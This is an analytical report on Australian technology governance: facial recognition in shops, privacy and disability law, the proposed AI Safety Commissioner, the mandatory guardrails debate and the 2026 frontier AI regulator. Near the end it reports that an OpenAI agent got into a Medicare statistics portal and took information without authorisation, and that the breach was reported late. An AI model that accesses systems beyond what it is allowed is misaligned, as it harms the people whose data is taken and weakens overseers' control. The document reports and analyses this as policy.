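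Bunnings announced on 1 December 2026 that it would scan customers' faces in most of its Australian stores (Information Age, *Bunnings to scan shoppers’ faces across Australia*, 2026). It will start in South Australia in February 2027. The company recorded 8,066 threatening or violent events in its stores in 2025–26. It promises to delete a customer's data within two seconds if their face matches nobody on its list. John Pane of Electronic Frontiers Australia, a digital rights group, objected that the system treats every customer as a suspect, and that Bunnings already has cameras, which help to investigate crime rather than prevent it.

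A regulator applying the model law might well have given Bunnings permission, since the Tribunal asked much the same question about proportionality. But the regulator would have decided before the scanning began, whereas the Tribunal ruled at least seven years after Bunnings first scanned its customers. The OAIC told Information Age that it had no role in approving the new rollout. Under the model law, Bunnings would need the OAIC's approval to go ahead. This change would put the burden of proof on the shop, though it is too small to settle whether shops should scan faces at all.

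Other retailers still have to work out the law case by case. The Commissioner ruled against Kmart in August 2025, and the Tribunal will hear Kmart's challenge in early 2027, according to OAIC's *Privacy Commissioner publishes updated guidance on facial recognition in retail spaces*. It also cites a survey in which the share of Australians who named facial recognition among the biggest privacy risks rose from 27 per cent in 2023 to 45 per cent in 2026. The Government committed in 2023 to new privacy protections for facial recognition, but LSJ's *When is facial recognition technology lawful?*, written after the Bunnings ruling, reports that the Government had not yet implemented them.

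Parliament regulated the Government's own face-matching services through the Identity Verification Services Act 2023. The Act permits one-to-one matching with consent and allows searches of many records only for narrow purposes, such as protecting undercover officers. Davis and colleagues draw the same distinction. The Act doesn't cover a shop or a state police force that runs its own system.

In June 2026, police in Western Australia began a facial recognition trial, using a marked van with technology from the Japanese company NEC, and did not consult the state's privacy commissioner (McConvey 2026, *Western Australia privacy commissioner not consulted on police facial recognition trial*). The privacy watchdog and Aboriginal advocates later called the consultation rushed and inadequate (Burt 2026, *Western Australia Police criticized for cutting corners on LFR consultation, PIA*). The model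 law would have required an authorised impact assessment and a face warrant. But a federal version of it would cover companies and federal agencies and might not reach state police, so Davis and colleagues wanted the states either to pass matching laws or to hand the subject to the federal Parliament.

### COVIDSafe and the right to sue

Parliament acted much faster on COVIDSafe, the contact-tracing app the Government released in April 2020. The app used Bluetooth to record which phones had been close to each other, so health officials could find people who had been near an infected person. As Commissioner, Santow accepted the public health purpose and argued for strong privacy safeguards. Within three weeks of its release, Parliament had made it an offence to use the app's data for almost anything except contact tracing, or to force anyone to use the app.

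Australian law can keep up with a technology when the Government wants it to, as it did with the COVIDSafe contact-tracing app. The app was voluntary, so it could work only if millions of people trusted it enough to install it. A shop's cameras don't depend on that kind of trust, because they record anyone who walks in.

Most privacy law relies on a regulator to act. Recommendation 21 called for a right to sue over serious invasions of privacy, as the Australian Law Reform Commission had in 2014. Parliament created the right in the Privacy and Other Legislation Amendment Act 2024, and it took effect in June 2025. A person can sue somebody who intrudes on her seclusion or misuses information about her, if she had a reasonable expectation of privacy and the invasion was serious and either intentional or reckless. She must also show that the public interest in her privacy outweighs any competing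 public interest, but she doesn't have to prove that she lost money.

This is one of the clearest cases of Parliament enacting what the Commission asked for, though most of the credit belongs to others. The right to sue might not help the woman turned away from the shop. The shop scanned her intentionally, but a court might not consider a two-second scan serious, and the shop would cite its interest in protecting staff. The Act also gives police and other public bodies broad exemptions, so the right is weakest against some of the users who worried Santow most.

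### Technology as an enabling right

Davis and colleagues are most suspicious of facial analysis, which is used to infer things like mood or intentions from a face. Yet they would let the regulator authorise a phone app that uses it to tell a blind person how another person is feeling. Santow's work on disability is largely about technology that can help people in this way, and the danger that they will be left out.

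The Commission described access to digital communication technology as an "enabling right", because people with disability need it to exercise other rights. If a blind woman's screen reader cannot read the form for a welfare payment, she may lose the payment. Calling access an enabling right doesn't create a legal entitlement by itself, but Australia has accepted accessibility duties under the Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities.

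The most important proposal is Recommendation 24, that the Attorney-General make a binding standard for digital communication technology under the Disability Discrimination Act. The Act already prohibits discrimination in providing goods and services, but a blind customer who can't use a shop's touchscreen payment terminal has to complain afterwards and argue about what the shop should have done. A standard would state the requirements in advance, and breaching it would be unlawful. Manufacturers would also know what to build, and making a product accessible from the start is usually cheaper than fixing it later.

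The other proposals in Recommendations 25 to 38 are more piecemeal. Farthing and colleagues wanted governments to meet recognised accessibility standards, favour suppliers that did the same, and keep staff available for people who cannot use digital services. Television channels would have to provide audio description, a spoken account of what is on screen, for at least 14 hours a week, rising later to 21. Free-to-air broadcasters would have to caption everything on their primary and secondary channels within five years, and streaming services would have their own minimum requirements. Emergency announcements would need captions and interpreters in Auslan, Australia's main sign language.

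The Commission also proposed cheaper broadband for financially vulnerable people with disability, because an accessible website doesn't help someone who can't afford the internet. It asked the National Disability Insurance Agency to review its funding rules, focusing on items such as computers, smartphones and internet plans. It also proposed that universities and professional bodies teach engineers to consider human rights from the start of a design.

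Governments have adopted some of these proposals, mostly in weaker forms. Australia's Disability Strategy 2021–2031 made accessible information and communication systems a policy priority, although the Commission had wanted accessible technology to be a separate outcome area. Federal agencies have had a Digital Inclusion Standard for their own services since 2025. The Commission published new guidelines that year on equal access to digital goods and services, but they do not bind companies. When the Government began reviewing the Disability Discrimination Act in 2025, the Act still had binding standards only for public transport, education and access to premises.

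### Boards and workers

HTI has also tried to change how companies behave without waiting for new law. For *The State of AI Governance in Australia* (2023), Lauren Solomon and Nicholas Davis drew on legal analysis and on surveys, interviews and workshops with more than 300 company directors and executives. About two-thirds of organisations were using AI or planning to. Many leaders did not know how existing law applied to it, and few companies governed it systematically. The study relies on what leaders reported about their own companies, and AI use has spread much further since. People who agree to discuss AI governance probably know more about it than those who don't, so the gap in knowledge may have been wider than the study suggests.

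HTI and the Australian Institute of Company Directors followed this in June 2024 with *A Director's Guide to AI Governance*. The guide recommends that boards make particular people accountable for AI, find out where the company uses it, and set policies and controls that match the risks. It also recommends that boards make sure staff have the right skills, assess the effects on customers and workers, and monitor systems while they are in use.

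The guide is voluntary but much more specific than a promise to be fair. Santow, the institute's co-director, wants enforceable law but accepts voluntary measures that support it. The guide fits that position reasonably well because directors already have a legal duty to act with care and diligence, and it explains what this may involve when the company uses AI.

Still, directors owe that duty to the company. If a bank's board ignores the guide and the bank's software unfairly rejects a loan applicant, she can't sue the directors for that. The guide may make it less likely that she is treated badly, but HTI's study of directors came before the guide, so it doesn't show by how much.

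Employees are in a similar position. For *Invisible Bystanders* (2024), HTI and Essential Research studied how nurses, retail workers and public servants experienced AI and automation. The workers generally felt that employers introduced the technology without involving them. They had practical knowledge of where it might help and where it would get in the way, and were not simply hostile to it. The discussions suggest that employers are missing useful information, since a nurse may notice a fault in a rostering system long before the board does. But they covered only three occupations, so they cannot show how common these views are across the workforce.

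Workers' lack of a say is more serious when the technology can be used to watch them. Tom Sulston of the advocacy group Digital Rights Watch warned, in response to the Bunnings announcement, that a shop could use facial recognition on its own staff to track how fast they work or how long they spend in the toilet. Bunnings says it will use the system only for safety and to reduce crime. Employees who doubt this can't easily avoid the cameras, as customers might by shopping elsewhere.

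In 2025 New South Wales proposed using workplace safety law to deal with some of these problems. Employers would have to ensure that "digital work systems", such as software that allocates shifts or deliveries, did not endanger workers' health and safety. In a submission to a parliamentary inquiry, the Human Technology Institute supported the intent but asked for targeted amendments to deal better with workplace surveillance and AI that allocates work. It also wanted a broader review of surveillance laws. A safety duty is well suited to software that sets a dangerous pace for warehouse workers, but it may do less about constant monitoring that doesn't make workers ill.

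## Who should oversee AI in Australia, and is new law needed?

Officials who enforce safety, credit, privacy and discrimination law may not know how to check AI. An inspector who can check a scaffold, for example, may not know how to check the software that sets the pace of work in a warehouse. The Commission proposed a new public body to help these officials, and revised the proposal between 2019 and 2021.

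### From innovation to safety

The Commission and the World Economic Forum first proposed the body in a white paper in January 2019. They called it the Responsible Innovation Organisation and wanted it to lead on AI governance. In the discussion paper that December, the proposal became an AI Safety Commissioner.

In Recommendations 22 and 23 of its Final Report, the Australian Human Rights Commission proposed that the AI Safety Commissioner be an independent statutory office. Its main job would be to train existing regulators. It would also monitor how organisations use AI, advise policy makers, and publish guidance on complying with the law. Regulators already know how to supervise banks' decisions about who can repay a loan, for instance. When a bank uses a model to make those decisions, the credit rules stay the same, but the regulator has to learn where models tend to go wrong.

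The Commissioner could also investigate or audit AI systems in some circumstances, though the Commission expected these powers to be used sparingly. The NSW Council for Civil Liberties wanted the Commissioner to have the power to ban systems and fine their owners. The Digital Industry Group, which represents companies such as Google and Facebook, worried that even monitoring could expose commercial secrets and put off investors. The Commission took a middle position. If the Commissioner found that a lender's model was biased, any penalty would presumably have to come from a regulator that could already impose one.

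The Australian Government would provide most of the money, and the Commissioner would have to consider how AI affects vulnerable and marginalised people. The Commission didn't mind whether the office stood alone or joined an existing body. It also suggested an advisory council with diverse expertise. All the members it gave as examples came from public bodies, although many people had said during the consultation that civil society should have more say.

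### Why not a regulator?

The Commission decided against a dedicated AI regulator because AI is a cluster of technologies with almost limitless uses, many of which don't affect anyone's rights. This is consistent with Santow's view that law should regulate uses, not technologies. A regulator that understands lending is better placed to supervise a lending model than one with only technical expertise. Groups as different as the Commonwealth Bank and the digital rights organisation Access Now agreed that no single body should regulate every use of AI.

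This is a good argument against giving one body responsibility for everything, but a weaker one for relying only on existing regulators, because a harmful use of AI might fall outside all of their responsibilities. The Commissioner could point out such a gap but couldn't fill it.

Contributors disagreed more over innovation. Some thought the new body should promote it, while others thought this would conflict with protecting rights. KPMG and the University of Technology Sydney saw nothing unusual in one body doing both. The Commission left promoting innovation out of the body's role, mainly because plenty of companies already have a commercial reason to promote AI, while few organisations are responsible for protecting people from it. It also expected people to adopt AI more readily if they trusted the institutions supervising it.

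Gilbert + Tobin thought this undermined the Final Report's own argument that trust in AI needs an integrated approach. The firm warned that a body with "safety" in its name and no interest in AI's benefits might make distrust of AI official and remind people of murderous film computers such as HAL. It preferred Britain's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which brought government, industry and researchers together to support responsible innovation. Australia's privacy regulator had also told the Commission that the British model had merit.

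The worry about the name now looks unfounded. Several governments, including Australia's, have since set up AI safety institutes, and there is no obvious sign that the word "safety" frightened anyone. The British centre was also less durable than its admirers hoped. Its government disbanded the advisory board in 2023 and renamed the centre in 2024, which is roughly what a statutory office is meant to prevent. But the firm was right that a body that only warns people may lose the attention of the companies it needs to persuade, especially if it can't fine them.

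No Australian government has created the AI Safety Commissioner. Nor does any appear to have published a formal response to the Final Report.

### The mandatory guardrails

After 2021 the debate moved from who should help regulators to whether regulators needed a new AI law to enforce. HTI's 2023 submission called for a framework AI Act. In early 2024 the Government appointed Santow to its temporary AI Expert Group, which advised on high-risk AI.

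That September the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2024) opened a four-week consultation on mandatory guardrails, which are binding duties for high-risk AI. The department proposed ten, including testing systems before use and letting people challenge the results. Parliament could write them into existing laws one by one, pass a framework law that other laws would draw on, or pass a single AI act for the whole economy.

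HTI's October 2024 submission, which Santow wrote with Sophie Farthing, Lauren Perry and Sarah Sacher, accepted either a framework law or a single act, if carefully drafted. The Senate Select Committee on Adopting AI had heard Santow's evidence about South Korea's deepfake ban. In its final report that November, the committee went further than the submission and recommended a single act.

The definition of high-risk is central, and HTI opposed basing it on a simple list of sectors. If every use of AI in healthcare counted as high-risk, it argued, so would a hospital's harmless use of AI to manage its stationery. But a supermarket that matched shoppers' faces to their social media profiles might not count, because supermarkets seem harmless. HTI wanted organisations to weigh several factors, including the setting, the effect on human rights, possible physical or financial harm, the likely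 benefits, and how severe and probable the harm was. To identify the relevant rights, it would use the list in a 2011 Act, under which Parliament checks new laws against Australia's main human rights treaties.

Organisations would assess themselves, but could ask an independent authority to review the result. A minister could declare a system high-risk or ban it. Defence and intelligence agencies would have to argue for each exemption before an independent body, much as police apply for a warrant.

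HTI hoped that human rights law would make the definition more certain, because courts have spent decades interpreting that law. It would probably be clearer than an undefined reference to "harm". But the test for balancing competing interests is proportionality, on which the Privacy Commissioner and the Tribunal reached opposite conclusions in the Bunnings case, so a company trying to work out in advance whether the guardrails apply might reasonably want a list.

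### Who could sue?

HTI wanted a regulator to enforce the guardrails, with power to investigate complaints, order changes and impose penalties. This could be one new regulator, an existing one, or several existing ones, each covering its own sector. An industry ombudsman was another possibility.

HTI had reservations about giving people a new right to sue over a breach of the guardrails. The guardrails mostly require organisations to follow a process, such as testing, and a company can skip a test without hurting anyone. HTI therefore preferred a "piggy-back" clause, which would let someone who already has a legal claim use the breach to support it.

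Suppose a bank refuses credit to a small business because of a scoring tool that is accurate only for large companies. The business sues the bank for breaching its existing duty to assess credit carefully. With a piggy-back clause, it could also argue that the bank broke the guardrails by never testing the tool on small businesses. The clause would not help a person with no existing claim, however badly the company had behaved.

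Letting people sue only if the breach harmed them seems a simple answer to HTI's objection to a new right. The clause HTI took as a model, from Victoria's human rights charter, is also not a strong one. A 2015 review of the charter recommended a direct route to a remedy, partly because the clause was so hard to understand.

Two of HTI's other proposals would help people who do have a claim. The guardrails law would include the Commission's presumption that whoever makes a decision using AI is liable for it. Organisations would also have to take reasonable steps to comply, a familiar standard in Australian law. To soften this, HTI suggested reducing the liability of companies that had complied in good faith.

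### How does this compare with the EU's AI Act?

The EU's AI Act bans a few practices and lists high-risk uses, such as deciding who gets a loan or a job. Companies that supply systems for the listed uses must manage risks, test the systems and keep records. Some organisations that use these systems must assess the effect on fundamental rights. The Act sets separate duties for the makers of general-purpose models.

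HTI favoured using the EU's definition of AI so that international companies wouldn't have to deal with a new one. Otherwise it preferred the simpler approach of a Canadian bill, which lapsed in January 2025 and so was never tested in practice. The EU also abandoned a proposed directive on AI liability that HTI had cited in support of its presumption.

In practice, the two approaches are closer than HTI's two examples suggest. The examples are better arguments against a list of whole sectors than against the EU's list, which names particular uses and so wouldn't cover the hospital's stationery. The EU's list does cover remote biometric identification, which would probably include the supermarket. The EU also lets a supplier show that a listed system poses no significant risk, provided the system doesn't profile people.

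The clearest difference is that HTI's law would have been stricter on security agencies. The EU's Act doesn't apply to AI used solely for military, defence or national security purposes, while HTI's law would have made those agencies justify each exception.

### Had Santow changed his mind?

In 2021 the Commission opposed a general law about AI. According to Gilbert + Tobin's summary, it reasoned that AI is not a precise legal term, and that it would be difficult or even impossible to draft an AI law that people could follow with certainty. Three years later, Santow and his colleagues at HTI still called AI "notoriously difficult to define", but proposed to proceed with a borrowed definition.

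HTI is a little evasive about this in its submission. It first declines to say whether the Government has the right mix of general and AI-specific law, and offers only to improve the Government's plan. Later, it argues that reforming existing laws one at a time won't be enough, and says it "favours enactment" of a guardrails law. This is a real change from the Commission's position, although the 2023 submission had already moved in that direction.

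HTI gives a practical reason for acting quickly. Global companies used to extend European protections to everyone, but by 2024 they had begun to treat Australians differently. Meta told the Australian Parliament that it let Europeans opt out of having their data used to train AI, but didn't offer Australians the same choice because Australian law didn't require it. Stricter enforcement of existing law wouldn't have helped. But this is mostly an argument for better privacy law, which needn't mention AI.

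The parts of the 2021 position that HTI kept were the focus on how organisations use a system and the aim of building on existing law. HTI also kept the idea of the Commissioner in a much smaller role, suggesting that an "AI Safety Commission (or similar)" might advise small businesses.

### The case against new AI law

The Productivity Commission, which advises the Government on economic reform, estimated in an August 2025 interim report on data and digital technology that AI could add about A$116 billion to the economy over a decade. It feared that badly designed rules would hinder this growth. It wanted the Government to look for gaps in existing law first, fix them with technology-neutral rules where possible, and use AI-specific rules only as a last resort. It also wanted the Government to pause the guardrails until that work was finished.

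Santow could agree with nearly all of this, since HTI had recommended the same sequence in 2023. The disagreement is about what to do in the meantime. HTI had addressed this in its 2024 submission, before the Productivity Commission's report, arguing that the harms are happening now, that piecemeal reform leaves businesses uncertain about their duties, and that the guardrails would not affect most of what small firms do with AI, such as data entry.

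Neither side had measured the effects of the guardrails they disagreed about. The A$116 billion is an estimate of what AI might contribute, not of what the guardrails would cost, and HTI didn't estimate how much harm they would prevent. The Productivity Commission's plan to review existing law first is sensible if the review has a deadline, but Australia's record on privacy reform suggests it might not have one.

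The Government largely took the Productivity Commission's side. Its National AI Plan of December 2025 contained no standalone AI act and relied on existing law. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe*, part of the plan, cites a Treasury review which found that consumers have the same strong protections for AI products as for ordinary ones. That finding is useful for products people buy, but it doesn't help someone whom a government agency or an employer has used AI to assess.

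The Government had announced an AI Safety Institute a week before it released the plan. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2025) said the institute would be able to assess AI's risks as they change. Like the AI Safety Commissioner, the institute is meant to offer expertise, not regulate. But it belongs to the department that promotes the AI industry, so it lacks the independence the Commission considered essential.

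### The regulator Australia is getting

The Government became more ambitious in 2026. On 15 July, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced an Office of AI in his department to coordinate policy, according to Clayton Utz's *From Principles to Power Points* (2026). The Prime Minister's *AI in Australia's interests* also introduced "Australian Standards for AI", which the Government presented as a way to secure AI investment on Australia's terms.

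That month's safety priorities were closer to Santow's concerns. The Attorney-General's Department listed more privacy reform, workplace safety, possible changes to consumer law, and a digital duty of care that would make AI companies build in safety. Capital Brief reported a fifth priority, a framework for automated decision-making. Most would extend existing laws, as Santow had long recommended, but in July they were still mostly plans and consultations.

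Then in September OpenAI told the Government that on 18 June one of its AI agents had got into a public website, the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service portal, and taken information without authorisation. Medicare is Australia's universal health insurance scheme. As ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reports, the information has since been made public, and it isn't clear that the breach broke any Australian law. OpenAI apologised for the breach and for its slow response.

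A parliamentary committee that began work in August wrote to Albanese with early advice. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reports that the committee wanted independent experts inside leading AI companies to report on safety, and early access to new models for security agencies. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the committee that the company would support mandatory incident reporting.

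On 10 November Albanese announced a regulator for frontier AI companies, which make the most advanced models. The companies would have to let outsiders evaluate their models, keep the models secure throughout development and use, and quickly notify the Government of incidents. The Government also accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review of the breach. One was to consider criminal penalties for egregious violations of the rules, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). In 2024 HTI had thought criminal penalties excessive, except in very serious cases where someone defied a regulator or a court.

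The table compares this regulator with the office the Commission had proposed.

| | AI Safety Commissioner (2021 proposal) | Frontier AI regulator (2026 plan) |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Promote safety and protect human rights, especially for people at greatest risk | Enforce safety and security standards |
| Scope | AI across government and business, especially in decisions about people | Frontier AI companies operating in Australia |
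| Powers | Advise, train, and sometimes investigate or audit | Enforce binding standards, with significant penalties |

The EU's AI Act already requires the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, secure them and report serious incidents, although Albanese called Australia a first mover. The Government has chosen rules for frontier models that are close to the EU's. It had earlier set aside its own version of the EU's rules for high-risk uses, which HTI had worked on.

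The breach fits poorly with the Commission's 2021 argument against a dedicated regulator. The Commission assumed that someone would be using AI for a purpose, such as lending, and that a regulator would already be responsible for that activity. Kwon told the committee that OpenAI staff could now stop a model's training if it accessed the internet improperly, which suggests that the agent was still in training in June. No bank or agency was using it, so no regulator was clearly responsible. A body that could only advise and audit could not have made OpenAI report the breach before September.

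Santow does not appear to have commented publicly on the November announcement. He has reason to support it, because in his earlier work he accepts technology-specific law where general law fails, and nobody seems sure that general law covered this breach. But the new regulator would do little about the harms that have concerned him most. Robodebt involved no frontier company, and the automation provisions he criticised in the NDIS bill concern a government agency. Even if a bank used a frontier model to reject loan applicants unfairly, the standards announced so far would govern how the developer secured and tested the model, not how the bank treated the applicants.

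The Government has not yet published the penalties, and Parliament may still widen the plan. Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI* reported on 24 November that the parliamentary committee had finished its work and made more than 40 recommendations, ranging from copyright payments to a new safety regulator.
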